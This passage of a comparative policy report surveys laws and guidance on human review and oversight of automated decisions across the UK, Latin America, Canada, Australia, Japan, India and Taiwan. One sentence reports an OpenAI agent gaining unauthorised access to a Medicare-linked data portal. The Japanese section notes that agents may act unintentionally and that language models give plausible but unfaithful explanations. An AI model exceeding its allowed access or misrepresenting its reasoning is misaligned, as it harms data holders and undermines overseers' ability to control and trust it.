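While the bill was in Parliament, critics told a committee that it removed the existing right for every decision that didn't use special category data. They also thought it might miss a chance to improve the safeguards, and objected to letting a minister redefine its central concepts. The Act as passed keeps the narrower restriction and the minister's powers, and does not list criteria for meaningful human involvement.

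Those criteria are therefore left to the regulator, which hasn't finished them. In July 2026 the ICO expected to publish the final guidance in winter 2026. Until then, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version remains available, although it covers an article that no longer exists. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions and powers on 30 September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

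The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. This duty began on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. A code would carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts must take it into account where relevant. In mid-November, the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance and the code as future work.

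Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) advises organisations to assess and document their systems without waiting for the code. The advice extends to organisations with no presence in the UK that offer AI-enabled goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

### The European Commission's view

The EU lets personal data flow freely to another country if the European Commission finds that the country protects the data adequately. If Britain lost that status, a company in Paris would need extra legal safeguards, such as special contract terms, to send staff records to an office in Leeds. The Act could have put the status at risk by departing from the EU's Article 22.

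The Commission renewed its UK data adequacy decisions on 19 December 2025. It found that UK law, including the changes in the Act, still offers protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, according to Hunton's *European Commission Renews UK Data Adequacy Decisions*. The renewal runs until 27 December 2031, and the European Commission (2025) plans to review how it is working after four years.

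The Commission was judging British data protection as a whole, and equivalent protection doesn't have to be identical, so its decision isn't an endorsement of Articles 22A to 22D. The decision also came seven weeks before the new articles took effect, when the Commission could assess their wording but not how organisations would use them.

The renewal doesn't relax EU law for British companies that operate in the EU either. If the supermarket chain also recruits for shops in Dublin, it still needs an exception under the EU's Article 22 before its software can reject those applicants automatically.

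## Brazil, Chile, Peru and Colombia: human review vetoed, proposed and enacted

In August 2018 Brazil passed a law that gave people the right to have a human review decisions that software alone had made about them. Four months later the government removed the requirement that the reviewer be human, though Brazilians can still demand a review. A bill that would restore the requirement passed the Senate in 2024 and has since stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Peru already has oversight rules for high-risk AI. Chile has a new data-protection law and an AI bill that has not yet passed, and Colombia's clearest rule comes from a case about a judge who used ChatGPT.

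### How Brazil lost its human reviewer

Article 20 of Brazil's data-protection law, the LGPD, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that affect a person's interests, including profiles of their work, spending, credit or personality. As passed, it guaranteed a review by a "natural person", meaning a human. In December 2018 the president issued a provisional measure, an executive order with the force of law that lapses unless Congress approves it. Nazareno and Pinheiro, advisers to the Chamber of Deputies, note that the measure dropped those words. The LGPD took effect only in 2020, so nobody used the original right.

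When Congress turned the measure into a permanent law in 2019, it restored the requirement for human review in a more flexible form. A natural person would have to carry out the review under rules from the new data-protection authority, and those rules would take into account the organisation's nature and size or the volume of data processing.

President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019. His reasons, given in Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), were that human review of every such decision would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would interfere with how banks assess credit risk. According to the message, this interference would reduce lending and make it more expensive, and could even affect inflation and monetary policy. The economy and science ministries, the comptroller-general and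 the central bank had all recommended the veto.

The argument about start-ups is weak, because the vetoed paragraph required the authority to consider an organisation's size. The argument about credit is more serious, but it depends on how many people ask for a review. Suppose a lender's software refuses 100,000 applications a year, 1% of the applicants object, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 500 hours, less than a third of one employee's working year. If 20% objected, they would take 10,000 hours and occupy about six employees for a year. The message gives no estimate of the number of requests or the cost.

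### One vote short

A coalition of civil society groups asked Congress to overturn at least three of the nine vetoes to the law, including the one on automated decisions, according to Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*. Congress considered eight of the vetoes on 24 September 2019 and overturned five. It left the ninth, on Article 20, until 2 October.

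Overturning a veto takes at least 257 deputies and 41 senators. The deputies voted first and must have rejected the veto, since the Senate votes only if they do. According to the transcript in Congresso Nacional's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2019), senators had gone back to their offices after a long day on pension reform, and the Senate's president asked staff to telephone the party leaders to bring them back. During the wait, several parties switched sides. The leader of the MDB, one of those parties, said that citizens needed an actual person to be responsible for their complaint.

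Forty senators voted to overturn the veto and 15 voted to keep it. The veto survived because overturning it required 41 votes, so the 26 senators who voted neither way had the same effect as votes to keep it. The result does not show that Congress had come to prefer automated review.

Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro spoke in favor of human review just before the votes were counted. He said people from the financial sector had complained to him about the cost, but he found it reasonable for a human to look at a matter as serious as the misuse of someone's data. Ribeiro is now in charge of the AI bill in the Chamber.

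### What an automated review is worth

Article 20 still guarantees a review. Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), a notice from the federal government's IT company, explains that another machine may now do it. The law doesn't forbid human review, so a company can choose to offer it.

How much an automated review helps depends on what went wrong. Take three people whose loan applications a bank's software has refused:

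- The first has somebody else's unpaid debt on file. If the bank corrects the record and runs the software again, the result may change, and a human would add little.
- The second sells food at festivals and earns most of the year's income in two months. The software treats irregular income as a risk. A second run on the same data will give the same answer, while a human could look at five years of steady annual earnings.
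- The third lives in a district that the model marks down too heavily. A loan officer reviewing one file probably wouldn't notice, but a different model might.

An automated review can therefore be useful if the data or the model changes. But Article 20 doesn't require either to change, so a company could argue that it complied by running the same model on the same data again. A court could well reject that argument, because a process that can't produce a different result is hardly a review.

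Article 20 also requires a company to explain, on request, the criteria and procedures behind the decision, although it may withhold information to protect trade secrets. If it does, the data-protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The second applicant could learn from the explanation that irregular income was the problem, but would still have no right to have a person consider the festival earnings.

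In 2024, the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, held that Article 20 allowed a driver removed from a ride-hailing platform to demand a review of the decision. The platform could suspend a driver immediately for serious misconduct, but then had to give the driver a chance to respond. That chance makes the review more useful, because software that only rechecks a score can't weigh a driver's account of a particular trip. But Article 20 still doesn't guarantee that a human will conduct the review.

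The data-protection authority has been slower to settle what the article means. In November 2024, more than five years after the veto, it opened a consultation on AI and the review of automated decisions.

### What the Senate's AI bill would restore

Bill 2338/2023 would regulate AI in general. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments and a deal between the parties, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The bill sorts systems by risk, based on how they affect people's lives and fundamental rights, and places heavier duties on the riskier ones.

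The Senate's text combines a right of challenge with operator control. A person affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for a review. The right to *human* review is qualified according to the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

Operators of high-risk systems would also have to arrange human supervision that prevents or reduces risks to people's rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. The bill as introduced in 2023 spelled out what supervisors must be able to do, in terms close to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act:

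1. understand what the system can and can't do, and control how it works
2. stay aware of automation bias
3. interpret the results correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or ignore, cancel or reverse a result
5. intervene in the system or stop it

An operator could forgo human involvement if it were provably impossible or required disproportionate effort, but would then have to take effective alternative measures.

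An exemption makes sense in some cases, such as software that adjusts a power grid within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each change. But "disproportionate effort" could also cover an employer that rejects 50,000 job applicants a year and keeps two people in its personnel department. The more decisions a company automates and the fewer staff it keeps, the stronger its case for an exemption. Colorado's phrase "commercially reasonable" creates a similar problem. The Brazilian bill's word "provably" suggests that the company would have to prove the effort is disproportionate, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as disproportionate.

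The bill would help the second loan applicant only if the bank's system counted as high-risk, a condition that Article 20 does not have. If the bill passes without amending Article 20, Brazil would have a broad right to a review that may be automated and a narrower right to human review.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the official record (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). Data Privacy Brasil (2025) analysed the 12 public hearings that a special committee held on the bill between 20 May and 30 September that year.

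The Chamber has adopted no changes, because it hasn't voted. The main events of 2026 were postponements:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote. Ribeiro's report was still being drafted. |
| July | The vote slipped until after the October elections. |
| October | The bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it. |
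| November | The bill was still stalled. |

Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first. The agreement matters because if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can reject the amendments. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described the result for companies as a regulatory vacuum, but this is an overstatement because the LGPD still applies to AI that uses personal data.

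The columnist Matheus Leitão blames lobbying for the delay to the AI bill. In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026), he describes a group of deputies aligned with the technology companies who have delayed both that bill and one on competition in digital markets. If the companies can't delay the AI bill any longer, Leitão expects them to try to remove its substance and leave the difficult subjects to later regulation. The law could then include a right to human review but leave a regulator to define it, much as the paragraph that Bolsonaro vetoed would have done.

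Lobbying is probably not the only cause of the delay. The bill also deals with copyright, and 2026 was an election year. The delay can also end. On 3 December the Chamber passed the competition bill and sent it to the Senate (Vilanova, 2026, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*).

Members of Congress have also put human review into at least two narrower bills, neither of which is law. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a consumer bill with a right to human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In November a Senate committee approved a bill on using AI and drones to protect the environment. It would require human supervision of decisions with legal effects, according to Senado Federal's *Avança projeto que prevê uso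 de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026). If software spotted illegal clearing in a satellite image, for example, a human would presumably have to be involved before the landowner was fined.

### Peru: oversight by decree

Peru passed its AI statute, Law 31814, in July 2023. The law is short and mainly promotes the use of AI for economic and social development. The government set out the detailed duties in a regulation issued by supreme decree in September 2025. The regulation is binding, so Peru has gone further than Brazil, Chile or Colombia in making general AI oversight law.

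The regulation prohibits some uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk. Organisations that put AI to a high-risk use must have it overseen by people who are trained for the task and can overrule or stop the system. This is operator control, as in South Korea. For example, a hospital that uses software to set the order of its surgical waiting list would need someone who understands the software and has the authority to change the order.

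The regulation binds both public bodies and private companies, and staggers the deadlines for companies by sector over about four years. Health, education, justice, security and finance come first, with about a year to prepare. Transport, commerce and employment follow, and then farming, energy and mining. The sectors with the most consequential decisions are near the front, although job applicants are covered later than borrowers.

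The regulation's main weakness is enforcement, because it has no fines of its own. A failure can lead to a penalty only if it also breaks another law, such as the consumer protection or personal data law. China's ethics reviews have the same gap.

Peru's 2011 data-protection law also lets people object to significant decisions based only on data processing that evaluates their personality or conduct. It makes exceptions, for example for contracts, but even then people must be able to defend their point of view.

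### Chile: a right in law and a duty in a bill

Chile has put one conception of oversight in a statute and the other in a bill. The right to contest decisions is in the statute, Law 21.719, a data-protection law published in December 2024 that takes effect on 1 December 2026. It lets people object to significant automated decisions, with exceptions much like those in Article 22 of the GDPR. Even when an exception applies, they can ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review, and can give their own view.

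If a bank's software rejects a loan application, a Chilean applicant therefore has a stronger claim on paper than a Brazilian one, because the Chilean statute explicitly provides for human involvement. But the bank still has to set up the process, and the law relies on a new agency to enforce it.

In Chile, President Gabriel Boric's government introduced an AI bill in May 2024 that makes human intervention and oversight its first principle. Under this principle, AI should serve people and work in a way that humans can properly control and monitor. The bill would make human oversight a design requirement for high-risk systems, alongside duties on risk management, data, record-keeping and accuracy. Companies would classify their own systems and would not need approval before launching them.

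The Chilean Chamber of Deputies approved the bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. Until the Senate also approves it, companies in Chile must respond to people who object to particular decisions, but have no general duty to supervise their AI.

### Colombia: the judge who asked ChatGPT

In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena ruled that a health insurer had to cover therapy and transport for an autistic child without charging the family fees. The judge had asked ChatGPT several legal questions, including whether an autistic child was exempt from the fees, and copied the answers into the judgment.

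In ruling T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court found that the judge hadn't violated the right to due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. But it held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning. Judges who use it must be open about this and check what it produces, and they remain responsible for the judgment. The court also told the body that runs the judiciary to write guidelines, and that body issued them in December 2024.

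The ruling reserves a decision for judges, as the American insurance laws do for doctors. It also considers whether the judge wrote the reasons before consulting a chatbot. This is a better test of independence than a signature, because a judge who has already written the reasons is much less likely to have taken them from the chatbot. The court could examine the Cartagena judge's questions and the chatbot's answers because the judge printed them in the judgment. It would be much harder to detect a judge who consulted a chatbot before writing and didn't disclose it.

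The ruling concerns judges, so it doesn't help people rejected by a bank or employer. Colombia's 2012 general data-protection law doesn't give people a right to human review of automated decisions either. In July 2025 the government introduced a general AI bill that would grade systems by risk and require human oversight of the riskier ones. Under the constitution, Congress may not consider a bill in more than two of its annual sessions, so this one has to pass by June 2027 or start again.

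### What they borrowed from Europe

All four countries have used European models, but they have enacted different parts of them.

| Country | Law | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Review of solely automated decisions, possibly by a machine | Human review and supervision for high-risk AI |
| Peru | Human oversight of high-risk uses, phased in by sector; an older right to object | None needed for these duties |
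| Chile | Human intervention on request, from 1 December 2026 | Oversight built into the design of high-risk AI |
| Colombia | Limits on judges' use of AI | Human oversight of high-risk AI |

Brazil's Article 20 applies more widely than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it covers decisions that affect a person's interests even if the effect isn't legal or similarly significant. But it provides only a right to review. It doesn't restrict automated decisions themselves, and since the veto it doesn't require a human to carry out the review. British companies must now offer human intervention after an automated decision, which Brazilian law doesn't require.

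Peru's law and Chile's bill adopt the AI Act's grading of systems by risk, but with much lighter procedures. Most of the cost of the European version comes from documents, tests and checks before a product goes on sale, which a small market can't easily demand of foreign developers. Peru's focus on organisations that use AI is therefore practical, because the government can inspect a clinic in Lima more easily than a laboratory in California. But the clinic still depends on the developer for a way to stop the system, and Peru has less influence over developers than the EU does.

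## Canada and Australia: oversight duties proposed and dropped

A Canadian bill comparable to Brazil's pending AI bill died in January 2025. Australia's government dropped a similar plan in December 2025, before introducing any legislation. Both proposals would have required private companies to keep high-risk AI under human oversight. Canada's federal directive requires this only of government departments.

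### Canada's first draft

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy law for private companies. KYE Protocol's *AIDA* lists the main duties. Companies would have had to determine whether a system was "high-impact", reduce and monitor its risks, keep records, publish a plain-language description, and notify the minister of serious harm. None of these duties would have required a human to oversee the system. The bill also left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies couldn't tell which systems it would cover.

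In March 2023 the industry ministry released a companion document explaining how it expected the act to work (Thompson, 2023, *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law*). One of its principles was human oversight. Developers were to design high-impact systems so that the people running them could oversee them meaningfully, including by interpreting the results. But the bill didn't contain this principle, so Parliament could have passed AIDA without making human oversight a legal requirement.

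### The amendments of November 2023

On 28 November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee amendments that put human oversight into the bill. The text and an explanatory guide, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), defined a high-impact system as one intended for any of seven classes of use:

- employment decisions
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, and its type, cost or priority
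- identifying people from biometric data, or assessing their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking online content
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

The company that first put such a system on the market would have had to build in features that allow human oversight. The company running it would have had to ensure that humans oversaw its operation. Matching duties would have applied to general-purpose systems, such as large chatbots.

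Dividing the duties between developer and deployer was sensible, but the bill left the content of both duties to regulations that nobody had written. Those regulations could have required a person to approve every decision, or only to read a monthly report.

AIDA's duty to stop a system was more specific. Suppose a company runs software that ranks emergency patients, and it gives low priority to a man having a heart attack, but a nurse notices in time. The company would have had to assess whether its safeguards against serious harm were working. If they weren't, it would have had to shut the software down until it had better safeguards, and report the incident. South Korea's rules require companies to plan a way to stop the AI, but AIDA also specified when they would have to stop it.

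AIDA would have done very little for people affected by AI systems. It would have required companies to let users comment on a system's performance, but a patient or job applicant is often not the user. Another part of Bill C-27 would have let people request an explanation of important automated decisions, but not a human review.

### Objections from both sides

Business lawyers and companies mainly criticised the definitions. Sookman (2023), in *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, called the list of high-impact systems vague and open-ended, and objected that the government hadn't set a risk threshold. He was writing about an outline the minister had sent in October, but the full text didn't set one either. Software that decides which hotel guests get a free late checkout would arguably have been high-impact, because it determines the type of service a person receives. The ministry answered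 that a low-risk use would need only minimal safeguards. The hotel's supplier would still have had to assess the possible harms, test its safeguards, write a manual and keep records.

Developers also worried that they would be responsible for what customers did with their systems. The amendments largely addressed this by giving developers and deployers separate duties.

Civil society groups and researchers thought the bill did too little to protect the public. In *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022) welcomed the attempt to regulate but argued that Canada had put far more effort into developing AI than into regulating it. In September 2023 a group of organisations and experts sent the minister OpenMedia's *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023).

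A witness told the committee in December 2023 that a ministry that promotes AI shouldn't also regulate it, because it would favour commercial interests, and that there had been no demonstrable public consultation (House of Commons of Canada, 2023). The amendments only partly dealt with the first complaint. They gave a commissioner the power to investigate and audit companies, but the commissioner would still have worked inside the ministry, and the minister would have kept the power to order a company to fix or stop a system. As for consultation, the ministry had collected extensive feedback, but only after introducing the bill.

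### How the bill died

Champagne urged the committee to pass AIDA quickly and warned that delay could leave AI unregulated for many more years. But his government had taken 17 months to produce the full text of the amendments. They were so extensive that lawyers at one firm merged them into the bill by hand to make it readable. Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023) warned in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* that the merged text might contain mistakes.

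The bill still hadn't passed thirteen months later, in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session, so the bill lapsed along with all other unfinished government bills.

The bill died with prorogation, but the new government could have reintroduced it and did not. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the next month that the government would put more weight on the economic benefits of AI and less on warnings and regulation. In September 2025 he set up a task force to advise on a new national AI strategy. Better drafting of AIDA might not have prevented this change of policy.

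### What Australia had in mind

The background to the Australian debate was Robodebt, a government scheme that wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people who had received welfare. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme compared benefit records with annual income data from the tax office, and often spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose someone was unemployed for half a year and earned A$26,000 in the other half. The averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while they were claiming benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, often with old payslips. It conceded in court in 2019 that it couldn't lawfully establish a debt this way.

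Staff checked such discrepancies until the scheme automated most of the work. But an employee applying the same formula by hand would have reached the same wrong answer. The scheme needed someone who could see that the formula was wrong and had the authority to stop using it.

### The ten guardrails

In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) proposed ten duties for companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI:

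1. Set up and publish an accountability process.
2. Manage risks.
3. Protect the system and check the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test the system and monitor it in use.
5. Make it possible for people to control the system or intervene in it, so that there is "meaningful human oversight".
6. Tell people about AI-enabled decisions, interactions and content.
7. Give affected people a way to challenge the use of AI or its results.
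8. Share information with other companies in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that outsiders can check.
10. Assess and certify compliance.

Under the fifth guardrail, people would have to be able to understand a system, oversee it and intervene where necessary. The person overseeing it would need access to information about its outputs and enough training to judge their accuracy. The paper acknowledged that a human can't always take part in real time, and that trying to involve one may make a system less reliable. In those cases, the developer should make it possible for a human to review the system's outputs and reverse a decision. Later review can correct a wrongly blocked bank card, which staff can unblock in minutes, but it can't undo the delay caused by sending an ambulance to the wrong patient first.

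The seventh guardrail would require a company to handle complaints internally, make someone responsible for human intervention when people complain, and give people enough information to contest a decision. It set no deadline and didn't specify how thoroughly a human must reconsider the case. Even so, the Australian proposal combined operator control with a way to contest decisions, which AIDA lacked.

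### Which systems were high-risk

The paper proposed principles for identifying high-risk uses instead of a fixed list. A company would consider the possible harm to a person's rights, health or safety, and legal position, and to groups, the economy, society and the environment. It would then weigh how severe and extensive that harm could be. Software that assesses whether applicants are suitable for a job would be high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. The paper also proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses.

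Principles are less likely than a list to cover harmless tools or miss new dangers. But they are harder to apply, and the company that would bear the cost of the guardrails makes the first judgment. The department was aware of the problem and asked whether a list would be better.

The guardrails probably would not have covered Robodebt. The paper defined AI as a system that infers how to generate its outputs, and Robodebt averaged income with a fixed formula, which involves little inference. The government was dealing with Robodebt separately through a planned legal framework for automated decisions in public services.

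### Three ways to make them law

| Option | How it would work | Who would enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt existing laws | Each area of law adds the guardrails it needs | Existing regulators | Slow, with gaps between sectors |
| Framework law | One law defines the guardrails, and other laws adopt them | Existing regulators | Limited by the powers in existing laws |
| AI Act | One law imposes the guardrails directly | A new or expanded AI regulator | May duplicate existing duties |

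The third option was modelled on AIDA, which was then still before the Canadian Parliament. The privacy regulator, OAIC, preferred the second option. Its *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* broadly supported the guardrails but warned that a separate AI regulator could cause duplication and confusion.

### The National AI Plan

On 2 December 2025 the Australian government published a National AI Plan without the mandatory guardrails. It would instead "continue to build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", as quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. According to the law firm Maddocks, the plan treats these laws as fit for purpose because they mostly apply to any technology, though the government could still make targeted changes as risks emerged.

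Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall called this a "major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025). Weatherall had been on the expert group that advised the government on the guardrails. Johnson reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (2025) that the government had given business what it wanted and partly accommodated unions that wanted workers to be central to the introduction of AI.

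The Australian government kept human control in voluntary guidance. In October 2025 its National AI Centre issued *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which condensed the ten guardrails of an earlier voluntary standard into six practices. The sixth is to maintain human control. A company that ignores this practice faces no penalty unless it also breaks a law.

### Whether the reasons hold up

The claim that existing law is adequate is hard to reconcile with the government's own findings. The 2024 paper reported that consultations had shown the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Many laws applied to companies using AI but not to those developing it, and often applied only after someone had been harmed. The paper also reported that people who made submissions overwhelmingly thought voluntary principles were no longer enough in high-risk settings. The government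 could have amended the laws before relying on them, but its plan dropped the guardrails before most of that work was done.

Competitiveness is a more serious reason for dropping the duties, but both governments had earlier used it to argue for regulation. Champagne wrote that uncertainty about the rules would discourage investment in Canada, and the Australian paper argued that rules similar to those abroad would attract it. By late 2025 the Australian government had taken the opposite view. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* describes a "light-touch" stance that seemed designed to speed up investment. There was little evidence on whether oversight duties attract or deter investment, because South Korea's hadn't yet taken effect and the EU's still hasn't.

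Vague drafting contributed to the Canadian bill's failure by delaying it until time ran out. It explains Australia's decision less well, because the government had not yet introduced a bill and could still have made the wording more precise. Both countries could have passed a general duty and settled the details later, as South Korea did, though companies there are still confused about what the duty covers.

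### Australia returns to regulation, for different risks

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced legislation for companies that develop the most advanced AI. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), these companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly to the government, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties on those that don't comply. They would also have to assess risks and publish information about their safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

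The announcement weakens the argument that existing law was enough, at least for the most powerful models. But it doesn't bring back the guardrails on human control and complaints, so an employer that uses ordinary software to reject job applicants would have no new duties.

### What a rejected tenant can do now

If a large property company's software rejects a rental application without human involvement, the applicant's options depend on where the company operates.

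From 10 December 2026, an amendment to Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make, and the kinds of personal information those programs use. The rule covers any computer program, so it would apply to a formula like Robodebt's. But it does not require an organisation to tell applicants that software rejected their application, explain why, or have a person review the decision. Most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt.

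In Toronto, the applicant can ask to see and correct the personal information the company holds, and can complain if the decision was discriminatory. Neither option gives the applicant a right to human review.

The applicant's position is strongest in Montreal, because Quebec has its own privacy law for private companies. Since September 2023, a company there has had to tell people when it makes a decision about them solely by automated means. On request, it must explain the reasons and let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

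## Japan, India and Taiwan: oversight as official guidance

Japan, India and Taiwan all want people to stay in control of AI, but the general AI statutes in Japan and Taiwan impose no fines, and India relies on guidelines. As with Australia's voluntary practices, a company can ignore the advice unless something else gives it force, such as a customer's contract, a regulator with powers under another law, or a court deciding whether the company was careless.

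### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Promotion Act has been fully in force since 1 September 2025 and mostly places duties on the government. The government must run an AI strategy headquarters, adopt a basic plan and issue a guideline on appropriate AI development and use. It must also study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise companies based on its findings.

Japan's AI Promotion Act has 28 articles, of which only Article 7 really addresses companies, according to the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026). Article 7 asks companies to try to make good use of AI and requires them to cooperate with government policy. The Act contains no penalties, so a company that refuses to cooperate breaks the law but can't be fined for it.

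This could change. In July 2026 the cabinet adopted a second basic plan that promises constant review of the system, including the Act itself.

### What the Japanese guidelines ask for

*AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) contains Japan's detailed advice. The internal affairs and economy ministries published it on 31 March 2026 to replace version 1.1 of March 2025. The ministries chose a non-binding text because legislation lags behind the technology and detailed obligations might hold back innovation. They warn that companies may lose business if society finds their efforts inadequate.

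The guidance on fairness is that companies should consider "timely human interventions, rather than letting AI make the decisions alone". A company that considers such interventions but decides against them has arguably still followed the guidance.

Under the guidelines, a company should do more when it uses AI to help evaluate a person. For example, an employer that uses software to score job applications should tell applicants about the software, have a human make a reasonable judgment that takes automation bias into account, and explain the evaluation to any applicant who asks. To limit over-reliance, the ministries suggest training staff in what the AI can't do and having reviewers work out their own reasons before they approve its assessment. A recruiter who follows the second suggestion has to find a reason in the application itself before rejecting an applicant with a low score.

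An annex, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026), helps companies decide whether a human should judge at all. Its criteria include:

- which rights or interests the output affects, and what the affected people want
- how reliable the AI is compared with a human
- how much time a human would have
- how capable the person making the judgment is likely to be
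- how much the decision needs convincing reasons
- how likely the training data is to contain bias against minorities

If the software is more accurate than a tired employee with ten seconds per case, the second and third of these criteria count against involving the employee. Most of the laws in other countries don't let an operator make that argument, although Australia acknowledged in its dropped proposal that involving a human can make a system less reliable.

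The annex advises companies to publish a policy on their use of AI when its output directly affects outsiders. They don't necessarily have to publish one if the AI only prepares a draft and a human truly makes the final decision, though the ministries still hope they will. As in South Korea, this gives companies a reason to describe their reviewers as more independent than they are. The consequence is smaller in Japan, where companies avoid only a recommendation.

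### AI agents in the 2026 version

The main addition in version 1.2 is advice on AI agents, which the guidelines define as systems that perceive their environment and act autonomously to achieve a specific goal. The annex warns that an agent could order products or delete files when nobody intended it to. Companies that provide agents should build in a way for humans to make judgments, and choose which steps need human judgment based on how important they are. They should also restrict the tools an agent can use and give it only the permissions it needs. Companies that use agents should check the logs regularly and have a human make the decision when the output could cause serious harm.

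One of the annex's examples is an airline's agent that suggests a destination, checks for available seats, chooses a flight and books it. Under this advice, the airline might let the agent search on its own but make it ask the customer before it pays. The ministries leave the airline to decide which steps are important.

In a note in the annex, the ministries expect that, as agents become more autonomous, human monitoring alone will often be unable to keep up with fast interactions between AI systems. They suggest studying new approaches, such as having AI systems monitor each other.

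Another weak point is that the annex expects human reviewers to base their judgment on the AI's explanations. The ministries' own summary of the changes, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), cautions that when a large language model gives grounds for a decision, it produces plausible reasons rather than describing its internal decision process. If an agent recommends cancelling a supplier's contract and cites late deliveries, the reviewer should therefore check the delivery records, because the explanation could sound plausible even if the deliveries were on time.

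### India's guidelines and its financial regulators

India's electronics and IT ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines advise against a separate AI law for now and rely on existing statutes, voluntary measures and targeted amendments. Their principle on human oversight, "People First", is one of seven and calls for humans to have final control over AI systems as far as possible. The accountability principle calls for clear responsibility, which the guidelines recommend basing on a company's role, the care it took and the level of risk.

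The Indian guidelines recommend human approval at critical decision points, but recognise that this doesn't work everywhere. In algorithmic trading, for example, software can place orders faster than a person can review them. For such cases, the guidelines suggest automatic safeguards, such as circuit breakers and limits built into the system. They also recommend that companies give people an accessible way to complain, but this doesn't guarantee that a human will reconsider the decision.

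The seven principles came from a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank and a financial regulator. The committee proposed them in August 2025 for banks and other lenders. In its version, AI should support human decisions but defer to human judgment, and the institution using the AI is accountable for the result. The committee recommended that each institution's board approve an AI policy and that humans oversee autonomous systems, especially in medium- and high-risk uses.

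A committee report is not binding, but the Reserve Bank of India licenses and inspects banks, and it can issue binding directions and impose fines. If an inspector asks to see the board's AI policy, a bank will find it hard to reply that having one was only a recommendation, even before the Reserve Bank makes it compulsory.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, has gone further with rules that, since February 2025, have made firms solely responsible for the output of any AI they use to serve investors, including AI bought from someone else. The rules don't require a human to check the output, but firms have a good reason to have someone check, because a stockbroker whose software gives a client unsuitable advice can't blame the developer. In June 2025 SEBI also proposed guidelines under which firms would put technically competent senior managers in charge of overseeing AI.

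### Taiwan: a framework that directs ministries

Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025. Article 4 lists human autonomy among the Act's principles, meaning that AI should support people's ability to decide for themselves and allow human oversight. The Act leaves detailed rules to the ministries in charge of each sector, and Article 16 requires a common framework for classifying risks.

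The digital ministry issued that framework, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), on 7 July 2026. It tells ministries how to write rules and doesn't itself impose duties on companies. Each ministry takes four steps:

1. List how its sector uses or plans to use AI.
2. Check each use against 20 types of risk.
3. Decide whether the use could cause serious harm.
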